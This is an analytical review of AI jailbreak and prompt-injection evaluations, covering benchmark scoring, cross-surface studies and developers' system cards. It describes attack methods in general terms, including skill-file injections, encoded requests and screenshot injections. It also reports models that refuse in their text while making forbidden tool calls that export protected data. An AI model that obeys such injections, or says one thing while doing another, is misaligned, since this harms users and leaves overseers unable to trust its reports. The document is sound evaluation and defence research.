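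A single score also makes change easier to notice. Franco's combined figure fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1, and anyone following it would have known to look closer. In a large table, readers could miss the same deterioration among the improvements, such as the drop in successful child-safety attacks by adaptive search from 10.2% to 5.5% between the two Fable models. However, Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general capability. A rising safety score may therefore show only that models are becoming more capable.

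Reporting scores by category also makes cherry-picking easier, because it gives a developer more figures from which to pick a flattering one. Fable 5.1 had the worst overall score of the three models, but Anthropic could truthfully have called it the most robust on child safety, by 0.13 percentage points. Developers can cherry-pick whole benchmarks just as easily. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, complained that developers reported results on a "narrow and idiosyncratic set of safety benchmarks". They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used in evaluations of leading models by March 2024. They responded by running the same five benchmarks on 24 models. A fixed set of tests prevents developers from choosing among benchmarks, whether the results are reported as a table or an average. But with a table, a developer can still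 choose which result to put in a press release.

Overall rankings can also be more stable than the detailed results they summarize. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the most successful attack method changed with the scoring procedure, but Vicuna was the most vulnerable model under all three procedures. This is modest evidence because it covers only three models, but it is consistent with Fable 5 ranking first under all of Franco's voting rules.

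### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched the most ambitious recent single score, its Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines five evaluations: the firm's versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, and its own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

The index's main advantage over an attack success rate is that it penalises a model for refusing too much. A model that refused everything would have a perfect attack success rate of zero but be useless. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

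Testing for needless refusals requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *FORTRESS* (2025) covers national security and public safety, where much knowledge has both harmful and legitimate uses, and pairs each adversarial prompt with a harmless version. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a similar idea, with one set of toxic prompts and another that only touches on sensitive subjects but tends to provoke needless refusals.

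With these tests, a model could no longer gain by refusing whenever a subject sounded dangerous. But the combined score hides how each model balances refusing harmful requests against answering harmless ones. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 86. So would a model that refused 90% and answered 78%. The second model would let through ten times as many harmful requests as the first, and a hospital and a bank might reasonably choose different models.

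Artificial Analysis also had to decide what counts as the product. It tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. This is a sensible way to measure misuse, but it is less useful to a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

### A headline with a breakdown beneath it

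The natural compromise, and roughly what Conley and Chang recommend, is to publish a headline figure with the categories underneath. This would solve the problem of models A and B, since anyone who looked below the 5% would find B's 20%. It would only partly solve the problem of C and D. The table would show that C is better in both categories, but the headline would still rank D first, and many readers would stop there. The headline is worth publishing only if the evaluator gives every model the same mix of cases.

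The breakdown must also use the right dimension. Readers could not have learned from a table of hazards that GPT-5.4 is weak in conversations and Nova 2 Lite on single prompts. They also cannot calculate union coverage from a table of success rates, however detailed, so evaluators who want to show what a persistent attacker could achieve have to publish it separately.

Some results should not be averaged together. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists separate figures for each model. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, these include a 5.7% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, a 6.2% chance for biological weapons, and an 8.0% rate of cheating on ordinary tasks when the model works as an agent. The mean of the three is 6.6%, but it doesn't describe how often any of these things happens. Weighting the categories by severity would not fix this, because the first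 two figures measure how often jailbreaks succeed and the third measures how often the model cheats.

A single score doesn't have to be an average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A purchasing department can understand a dollar figure as easily as a percentage, and resistance to expensive attacks can't offset weakness to a cheap one.

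Readers don't always focus on the figure the developer intended. VentureBeat, for example, led its story about Opus 4.8 with the figure from before safeguards engaged. Reporting the average and the worst category's rate together would leave less room for this and would still fit in a buyer's spreadsheet. Model A would be "5% average, 5% worst" and model B "5% average, 20% worst". But evaluators would first have to agree on the categories, because the worst rate depends on how many there are. In Franco's study, Fable 5's worst rate is 5.15% with ten categories and at least 21.7% with 55.

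## Does safety training protect every category equally?

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, from which it picks up languages, file formats, codes and writing styles that nobody set out to teach it. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. Developers reward the model for refusing harmful requests, and often for ignoring instructions planted in web pages or files. They hope the model will learn a general rule from these examples. If it learns something narrower, it may refuse a request in plain English but answer the same request in a form that the examples never included.

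*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this problem mismatched generalisation, in which a model's abilities extend to some kind of input but its safety training does not. The main example was encoded text. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models of the time, could read encoded requests and would answer them even when they refused the same requests in ordinary words. The paper described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which an attack sets the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe. Attacks based on these two ideas succeeded on all 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-team exercises.

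Wei and colleagues could not see either company's training data, so they inferred that encoded requests were missing from it. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still treated their account as a prominent hypothesis and noted that researchers understood little about why particular attacks work. If the hypothesis is right, a model could be vulnerable through an unfamiliar surface, such as a coding tool, as well as through an unfamiliar attack method, such as an encoding. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that a model might resist two techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training.

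### The same models in a browser and a coding tool

Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, looked for this kind of gap between surfaces by attacking Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in both a browser and a coding tool. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

For the browser test, Saban built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal. An agent had to complete multi-step tasks on these sites, such as filling in a leave request, while the pages contained prompt injections. The 56 injections were all written by hand and fell into eight families, including fake authority and credential phishing. A program checked what the agent typed and clicked for signs that it had obeyed an injection.

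The benchmark has 793 episodes, each a single run of one task. Of these, 635 used the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and 158 used the newer Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban excluded 18 of the newer models' runs because the answer key for a bank-balance task was out of date, and found no successful attacks in the remaining 140 (82 with Sonnet 4.6 and 58 with GPT-5.4). Four of the 140 were control runs without an attack, so attacks succeeded in 0 of 136 attempts. The excluded task had produced two successes, one against each newer model, in which the agent stopped after seeing a notice that the work was already done. Even with that task included, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 158 runs. The detector seems to work, because it recorded successes in about 6.5% of the single-step runs on the older models.

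Saban also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. One version told Sonnet 4.6 to follow any notice it saw on the page. The model still obeyed no injections across 24 runs with four different system prompts, which suggests that its resistance came from training rather than the system prompt.

The coding test used a companion benchmark in which the agent loads a "skill file", a document that explains how to do some kind of task. The person using the agent is innocent, but an attacker has written the file and wants the agent to leak passwords or send the code elsewhere. The results were very different:

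| | Browser, all attacks | Coding, most successful method | Coding, all methods tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 82 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 120 (three methods) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 58 | 79 of 100 | 227 of 340 (six methods) |

All the successful attacks on Sonnet 4.6 used one method, which overloads the agent with routine steps. The other two methods failed in all 80 attempts, although one of them succeeded 79 times in 100 against GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 was therefore completely vulnerable to one attack but showed no vulnerability in testing to two others on the same surface.

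Saban attributes the difference between the surfaces to uneven attention. Researchers have attacked browser agents heavily and in public, which gave developers plenty of attacks to train on, while injections through skill files are comparatively new. Anthropic's own browser figure fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6, and Saban argues that this improvement didn't extend to coding. The study has no coding results for Sonnet 4.5, so it can't establish this. Sonnet 4.5 might have done even worse on coding, in which case some of the protection did carry over.

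### How far the browser and coding results can be trusted

The attacks differ between the two tests, although Saban writes that only the surface changes. An agent has no reason to take orders from a web page, but it is supposed to follow a skill file, so it has to work out which of the file's steps to leave out. That is a harder problem, even though, as Saban answers, an innocent user meets hostile content in both cases.

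The coding attacks may also have been better than the browser attacks. Their version numbers run from 1 to 54, and those behind the results in the table start at 32, which suggests many rounds of revision. The browser attacks also became more sophisticated during the study, but each combination of task and attack got only one to three runs. Scoring differed too, since a language model judged the coding runs. The study has one author and covers only two models and two surfaces.

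A broader test of command-line agents gave less extreme results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried 56 kinds of injection on 19 models, including Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, running each combination of model, task and attack once. Attacks succeeded between 3.2% and 41.9% of the time, depending on the model, so GPT-5.4's rate was at most 41.9%, compared with 66.8% across the six methods in the skill-file test. Both figures could be right, because *INFUSE* planted its injections in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. "Coding" seems to cover several surfaces that models protect to different degrees.

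Anthropic's tests of a newer model, Fable 5.1, support the general pattern. The model also resisted injections far less well on coding tasks than on desktop tasks.

### Uneven protection inside the browser

Part of the browser test covered attacks that other researchers had published with headline success rates of 42% to 98%. Most of the original wording was never public, so Saban rebuilt several of the attacks by hand from the descriptions in the papers. The rebuilt attacks failed in all 40 runs, which is also evidence about how much a published description helps an attacker.

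Saban's explanation is that the wording matters more than the technique. Some of the strongest attacks use wording found by automated search, which can look very odd. A person who follows a description of the technique instead writes something that sounds like the injections in a model's safety training. If Saban is right, this would be mismatched generalisation within a single surface, with models protected against ordinary-sounding injections but exposed to strange ones.

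The evidence for this explanation is thin. Saban also ran a simple automated attacker that searched for odd wording, and it failed in all 100 attempts. It had only five tries at each target, so a stronger attacker might still succeed, but the result doesn't support the idea that odd wording gets through. A simpler explanation is that the published rates come mostly from older models and the newer ones are more robust. Some attacks on GPT-5.4 may also have failed because the agent wasn't capable enough to carry them out. It failed to complete the email task in all ten of its runs, and an agent that can't finish its own task may not get far with an attacker's. In runs where the agent did complete its task, the rebuilt attacks failed all 28 times, a much smaller sample than the headline figure of 140.

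A further 50 runs on the same two models make the browser look less secure. These runs used attacks from another benchmark, VPI-Bench, which reach the agent through screenshots. The agent started doing what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups and 5 of 20 runs with text inside emails and chat messages. In most of those five, a login page stopped the agent before it could send anything. The samples are too small to give a good estimate of the difference, but they do show that "0 of 140" applies only to particular attacks and isn't a score for browsers in general.

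### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands for tasks such as searching a database or sending a file. Safety training has mostly rewarded good behaviour in text, because the people who rate a model's answers read text. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses a request in its reply also refrains from carrying it out through a tool call.

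They gave six models imitation tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. The models then received requests for protected data, some of them plain and others in the form of jailbreaks. Fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden, and a search for typical phrases determined whether the model's final message was a refusal. A message that contained protected personal data never counted as one. The study's main measure is the overlap:

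GAP rate = (runs with a refusal in the text and a forbidden tool call) ÷ (all runs)

In one pharmaceutical run, the model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules while it called the tools to fetch and export the data. Such cases occurred in every model, even when the system prompt included an instruction to check that each request was authorised. With that instruction, there were 219 cases in about 4,500 runs, or just under 5%.

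The rate looks very different as a share of refusals. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its written reply in 266 runs but still made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Anyone reading only the replies would have missed those calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 7% of the runs where it refused.

Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound, because the tool calls come before the final message. A model that fetched a record, noticed that it was private and declined to pass it on would be counted the same way as one that meant to deceive. Cartagena and Teixeira respond that the query is already a violation. That is a reasonable standard for medical records, but the 219 cases can't all be evidence that a model says one thing and does another.

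The ranking of the models is also hard to interpret. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time. This result is partly built into the test, because in four of the six fields any call to a tool that reads data was a violation. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it reluctant to use tools, even if it got no better at telling permitted requests from forbidden ones.

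On average, the models avoided forbidden calls in 56% of runs on employment records and 54% on legal ones, but in only 20% on education and 21% on computer infrastructure. Cartagena and Teixeira write that no model reverses this order of difficulty, but their figures contain an exception. GPT-5.2 did better on infrastructure (38%) than on pharmaceuticals (16%), while DeepSeek V3.2 did the reverse (5% and 15%). An average over several models would mislead a hospital choosing between those two.

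The study did not test the same requests on the models without tools, so it doesn't measure how much protection is lost when models go from chatting to using tools. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an older experiment by Kumar and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this. A browser agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks when people had reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat. The rewording probably accounts for some of that difference, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

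### Different attacks, different internal features

If all jailbreaks worked through the same mechanism inside a model, training against some of them might block the rest. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for such a mechanism in five small models with public weights. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, then trained "probes", small programs that use a model's internal state after it has processed a prompt to predict whether the attack will succeed.

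The probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model, and more than 80% for three of them, on attack methods that had appeared in their training. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and trained probes on nine at a time, keeping the tenth for the test. Average accuracy on the unseen method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Different attacks therefore seem to succeed through different internal features.

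This makes it plausible that a fix for one method would leave others open, but it isn't direct evidence about safety training, since a model could learn a more general rule than a small probe can. Probes carried over more reliably in only one of the five models, a Mistral model that Kirch and colleagues describe as not tuned for safety. Perhaps safety training blocks attacks one kind at a time, so that the ones that still succeed have little in common, but one model is weak evidence for this.

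The Mistral model also shows that scores can be uneven without any safety tuning. The median attack method succeeded against it 26% of the time and the best more than 90% of the time. Some methods must therefore simply work better than others, for example because they leave the request easier to understand. Part of a gap between two method categories may have the same cause rather than reflect safety training.

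### Gaps that developers choose

Developers know about some of the weak categories and have decided to put their effort elsewhere. The clearest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Davies's team took five hours to get past one model's safeguards for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies investing specifically in defenses against a narrow set of requests.

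AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), found much more progress in biological safeguards than in other categories. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the biological safeguards rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. An attack that was already public broke the first system, while the second required a new one. Over that period, several companies added new kinds of safety training, filters that monitor conversations in real time, and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers found.

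Part of the reason is that a filter may cover only one subject. A filter for biological weapons does not block fraud. AISI also points out that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because fewer legitimate requests resemble them. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless requests on its subject. If that subject makes up 0.1% of all requests, the filter wrongly blocks about one request in 20,000. If the subject is computer security and makes up 10%, it wrongly blocks about one in 200, and customers will complain. A developer can reasonably accept weaker protection there, especially if it considers the possible harm less severe.

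An attack success rate can't be used to tell whether a developer chose to leave a gap in protection or never noticed it. Outsiders can argue about the priorities behind a deliberate gap, but an unnoticed one needs to be fixed. Both kinds can occur together. Even within a single category of misuse, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, which no developer is likely to have planned.

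Filters can also suffer from mismatched generalisation. If the attacker and the main model exchange messages in a language or encoding that a weaker filter cannot interpret, the filter misses the exchange. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Later evidence supports their argument. In a public competition that AISI analysed with Gray Swan, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

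The institute's times are limited evidence about training because they measure the whole product, including its filters and monitors. They don't show how much of the five hours the model alone would have withstood. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the skill of a small team and on which attacks that team already knew.

### Evidence that protection does carry over

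Some results suggest that safety training protects more broadly. Developers had claimed before 2023 that it generalises from one language to another, and Wei and colleagues saw their encoded attacks only as a reason for caution about how far this extends. In Saban's browser test, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted attacks from all eight families on several kinds of website, though this shows broad protection only within the browser.

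A large competition run by Gray Swan provides better evidence across surfaces. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, in 41 scenarios that covered tool use, coding and computer use. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Coding made up 15 of the 41 scenarios, so if participants spread their attempts evenly, the success rate against Opus 4.5 in coding was below 2%, even if every success was in coding. This suggests that the model's protection isn't limited to the browser.

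However, participants did not spread their attempts evenly, and an attack counted as a success only if it also left no trace in the agent's final message, which lowers every rate. The competition also found attack strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several families of models. Dziemian and colleagues interpret this as a fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. If many scenarios share a weakness, the same remedy might help in many of them.

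General instructions can help on more than one surface. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a safety reminder to the system prompt, all six models made fewer forbidden tool calls, and GPT-5.2 avoided them in 73% of runs, up from 31%. In the command-line tests by Nguyen and colleagues, adding protective instructions to the prompt cut the attack success rate on a deliberately difficult subset from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models became worse at their tasks. Filters designed for chat were much less effective, and attacks on that subset still succeeded about 44% of the time.

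In Franco's comparison of Claude models, Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all ten hazard categories. But nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Fable 5 learned a general rule or was trained on all ten, and its blank replies suggest that filters account for some of the improvement.

Outsiders face the same difficulty with every commercial model because they can't see what it was trained on. A developer could settle the question for its own model by leaving one attack method or surface out of safety training and then testing the model on it, much as Kirch and colleagues did with their probes. The score on the omitted category would be a far better guide to how well the model will resist attacks not yet invented.

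## What do developers publish in their system cards?

Outsiders can't see a commercial model's training data, and they can't switch off its filters unless the developer lets them. For most readers, the system card is therefore the best evidence of how well the model itself resists attacks. Developers publish attack results in their cards, but each company breaks them down differently.

The table compares Anthropic's recent cards for its Claude models with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). All three companies report the share of attacks that succeeded or failed, while Google reports changes relative to another model.

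| | Anthropic | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by harm | Yes, for harmful requests | Yes for difficult requests; three harms for fixed jailbreaks | No, one pooled set of serious crimes |
| Split by method | Single messages and conversations | Fixed prompts and adaptive conversations; direct and indirect injection | Jailbreaks by the user and through the system prompt |
| Split by surface | Four surfaces for prompt injection | Agent tasks separate from chat | Chat, agent tasks and injections |
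| Filters | Results with and without | Off for harmful requests and jailbreaks | Filter scored separately for Grok 4.1 |
| Attempts | 200 per scenario in the main injection tests | A curve by attempt budget for conversations; an average per attempt for injections | Not in the results table |

### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic has reported prompt injection by surface throughout 2026, so its cards should be the easiest to follow over time. VentureBeat reported that the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 split the results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without extra safeguards. On a graphical desktop, with the model set to reason for longer, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and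 57.1% with them.

The desktop figures measure different things. The 17.8% is the chance that a single attempt works, while the 78.6% must be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the cumulative success rate would have passed 78.6% on the eighth attempt and reached practically 100% long before the 200th. In about a fifth of the scenarios, all 200 attempts evidently failed, and some of the other scenarios must have been very easy to break.

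The test may also have been small. The smallest number of scenarios that can produce both 78.6% and 57.1% is 14, with 11 broken without safeguards and eight with them. If there were 14, the safeguards reduced the number of broken scenarios by three, and each scenario accounted for about seven percentage points.

In May, Anthropic's browser figures for Opus 4.8 drew attention: 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The browser figure for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, had been 1.29%. The 31.5% figure is 24 times as high, but it is hard to believe that browser security became that much worse. The jump could come from a stronger attacker, a change from counting attempts to counting scenarios, or filters that were on in one test and off in the other.

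The coding results are a rare case in which readers can separate a change in the model from a change in the test. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reported that adaptive attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. In September, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, but a filter in that test passed most requests to Opus 4.8, and every success was against that model. The rate for Opus 4.8 therefore went from about 2% in one card to more than 9% in another. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had started using a stronger attacker, although a difference in filters could also have contributed.

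On the desktop, by contrast, the attack success rate fell from 17.8% per attempt for Opus 4.6 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1. If attackers were getting stronger over those seven months, as the coding results suggest, most of this improvement is probably real. Diverting requests between models makes it harder to tell which model is responsible for the improvement.

Opus 5 followed in July, and press accounts reported a 0% attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios. To use that figure, a reader would also need to know how many attempts the attacker made in each scenario and whether the filters were on. Filters alone had reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 the company's least prompt-injectable model yet but admitted that the evidence, which was on page 73, was "a bit buried in the system card".

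Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also reports results on ordinary harmful requests separately for claude.ai and the developer interface. The model handled these requests better on claude.ai, where a system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the developer interface with no system prompt. A company that builds on the developer interface would have to write those instructions itself.

Fable and Mythos share one system card. For version 5, Anthropic reported agent-security results for Mythos 5 and applied them "by extension" to Fable 5. This is cautious in one sense, because Fable has stricter safeguards and should do at least as well. But Fable customers get a score for a different configuration from the one they use.

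The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that their system card still has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems and another on malicious influence campaigns. Anthropic again built both from one model, so there is still a question of which configuration a score describes.

### OpenAI's results by harm

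OpenAI's most detailed breakdown is by type of harm, but most of its results don't come from attacks. They come from "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations resembling difficult ones with real users. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and runs it on the model without the surrounding filters. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A bad score for self-harm therefore means that the model mishandles hard cases, and doesn't show that an attacker can easily jailbreak it.

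OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model would break OpenAI's rules in ordinary use. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship model, rewrite the final reply in each, and used automatic labels to find replies that broke the rules. From this it forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. It also forecast that violations involving sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%.

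This method weights each category by real users' behavior rather than the test designer's judgment. But few of those users are attackers, so the forecast is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve. OpenAI also used a lenient statistical threshold and didn't correct for testing many categories at once, so about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed.

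For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested jailbreaks separately, using attackers that could probe, adapt and escalate over a conversation, and combined the results into a "worst-case defender success rate". With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving harmful help in all *n*. This is the same idea as counting the scenarios that an attacker broke at least once, but from the defender's side. The measure is demanding, and it depends on the judge as well as the model, because one response wrongly flagged as harmful in a long series of attempts counts as a defeat. OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive" and said that Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5.

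In September, the GPT-6 Astra card added a fixed set of jailbreak prompts split into three hazards: biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI gave margins of error for these results, which is still uncommon. It took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, which helps show whether the model has learned a general rule or only to resist the attacks it was trained on.

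The comparison with older models is less informative. OpenAI had instructed the attacking models to get past earlier GPT models, and it acknowledges that those models' lower scores are therefore expected. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10% of all possible attacks, independently of each other. If a tester collects only attacks that beat the old model, the old model will fail on all of them and the new model on about 10%. The new model will then look ten times as secure, even though the two are equally robust.

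OpenAI announced that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts in the same way, that selection explains part of the gap. Astra also improved against the adaptive conversational attackers, which were quite different from the ones in its training. That improvement is better evidence that at least some of the gain is real.

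The improvement did not last into the next major version, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. OpenAI reported that jailbreak resistance had got worse during development, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting this plainly and noted that the adjustment only partly solved the problem. Filters can completely hide this kind of regression. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version without biological filters that rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, while versions with the full production safeguards always refused them.

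### Why 0.963 and 31.5% cannot be compared

OpenAI scores prompt injection by the share of attacks the model resists, so a higher score is better. The GPT-5.6 card has results for several generations of models on two tests. One, "Connectors," covers known attacks that arrive through connections to outside services. The other uses stronger versions of the same attacks in search results and tool outputs.

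| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Search and function-calling | 0.423 | 0.568 | 0.697 | – | 0.910 |

The first row looks like a problem solved within a few model generations. But in the card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI had explained that its injection tests came from the same data as its training, and so did not show how the model would handle new attacks. A near-perfect score on such a test shows that the training worked on the attacks it contained. (Size doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, scored 0.946 on the second test, ahead of Sol's 0.910.)

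The score usually quoted for GPT-5.5's system card is a single figure, 0.963. In a later OpenAI table, the same model scores 1.000 on Connectors and has no score listed for the other test. OpenAI cautions that it tests recent snapshots of its older models for comparison, so their scores can differ from those at launch.

Whether GPT-5.5 looks more or less vulnerable than Opus 4.8 depends on which of Anthropic's two browser figures the reader uses. A score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, if that is the right figure, means that 3.7% of attacks succeeded. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 without safeguards is 31.5%, which would make its model more than eight times as vulnerable as OpenAI's. With safeguards on, the figure is 0.5%, which would make OpenAI's model about seven times as vulnerable as Anthropic's.

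The number of attempts could account for the whole difference. If each attack has an independent 3.7% chance of success, an attacker who gets ten tries will succeed at least once 31.4% of the time (1 − 0.963^10). The same model could therefore produce both headline figures if one developer counted single attempts and the other counted scenarios with ten attempts each. This does not show that the two models are equally secure.

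Even if developers agreed on a unit and an attempt budget, their tests would still use different attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on one surface with attacks it already knew. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in a browser, where pages can contain almost anything, and its coding tests from the same period used attackers that adapt. A model will nearly always score better against a fixed list of known attacks than against an attacker that learns from each failure. Both companies now also use outside tests from Gray Swan, which are a better basis for comparison because the same firm designs them.

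OpenAI has since changed its method. On 3 August, almost four weeks after publishing the GPT-5.6 card, it added results from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that trains by playing against models and keeps discovering new strategies. OpenAI reports separate scores for direct attacks, which come from the user, and indirect attacks, which reach an agent through third-party content.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% on indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% on direct attacks. The 96.23% appears to be GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If so, that model has at least three injection scores (1.000, 0.910 and about 0.962), all of which can be correct.

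The change is clearer as an attack success rate, which fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI averages this rate over all attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with the 200 attempts that Anthropic allows would still succeed at least once about 34% of the time. The figure would be lower if the successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, as they did in Anthropic's coding test, but readers can't tell from a per-attempt average whether they do.

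### xAI and Google

xAI has the most compact format and, in some ways, the most consistent. Its cards repeat the same five rows for model after model. Three concern chat. The fourth uses AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and the fifth uses AgentDojo, which tests whether injected text can hijack an agent. Here are the results from xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and the card for Grok 4.20, all converted to percentages:

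| | Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Grok 4.1, thinking version (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak by the user | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| With a jailbreak in the system prompt | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| AgentHarm | 17% | 14% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | 26.9% | 5% | 33% |

The conversion requires some interpretation because xAI's card for Grok Code Fast 1 lists 0.00 for the chat rows and 17.0 and 26.9 for the agent rows in the same column, without units. The agent figures make sense only as percentages, while the later cards use fractions throughout.

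The converted table shows differences between categories that an average would hide. Grok 4.20 hardly ever helped with harmful requests in chat, but it carried out 30% of the harmful agent tasks, and injections succeeded against it a third of the time. Both agent results were clearly worse than Grok 4.1's. xAI accurately summarised the model as refusing almost all harmful requests in chat and "most requests" on AgentHarm, but this summary leaves out the decline from Grok 4.1.

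Oddly, adding a jailbreak made the thinking version of Grok 4.1 safer. It answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% of the same kind of request with a jailbreak added, a resilience gap of minus five percentage points in MLCommons terms. Perhaps the jailbreaks were familiar enough to make the model more cautious. xAI had found with the coding model that a warning about jailbreaks greatly reduced their success. When a model scores better with a jailbreak than without one, the result probably reflects which attacks were used more than how well the model resists jailbreaks.

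xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) explains that all the chat results come from one internal set of requests about serious crimes, which the company has reused since Grok 4. Reusing the set helps readers compare models over time, but the results combine very different harms, including child sexual abuse material, into a single rate.

xAI's emphasis has also shifted. The card for Grok 4.5 describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities, so that readers know where it is most useful, as xAI puts it there. Strengths and limitations both fall under that purpose, but it is a different purpose from documenting risk.

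Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gives safety results as percentage-point increases or decreases compared with another model. These results come from automated tests, not from human reviewers or red teaming. The card refers readers to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for the testing approach and safety policies.

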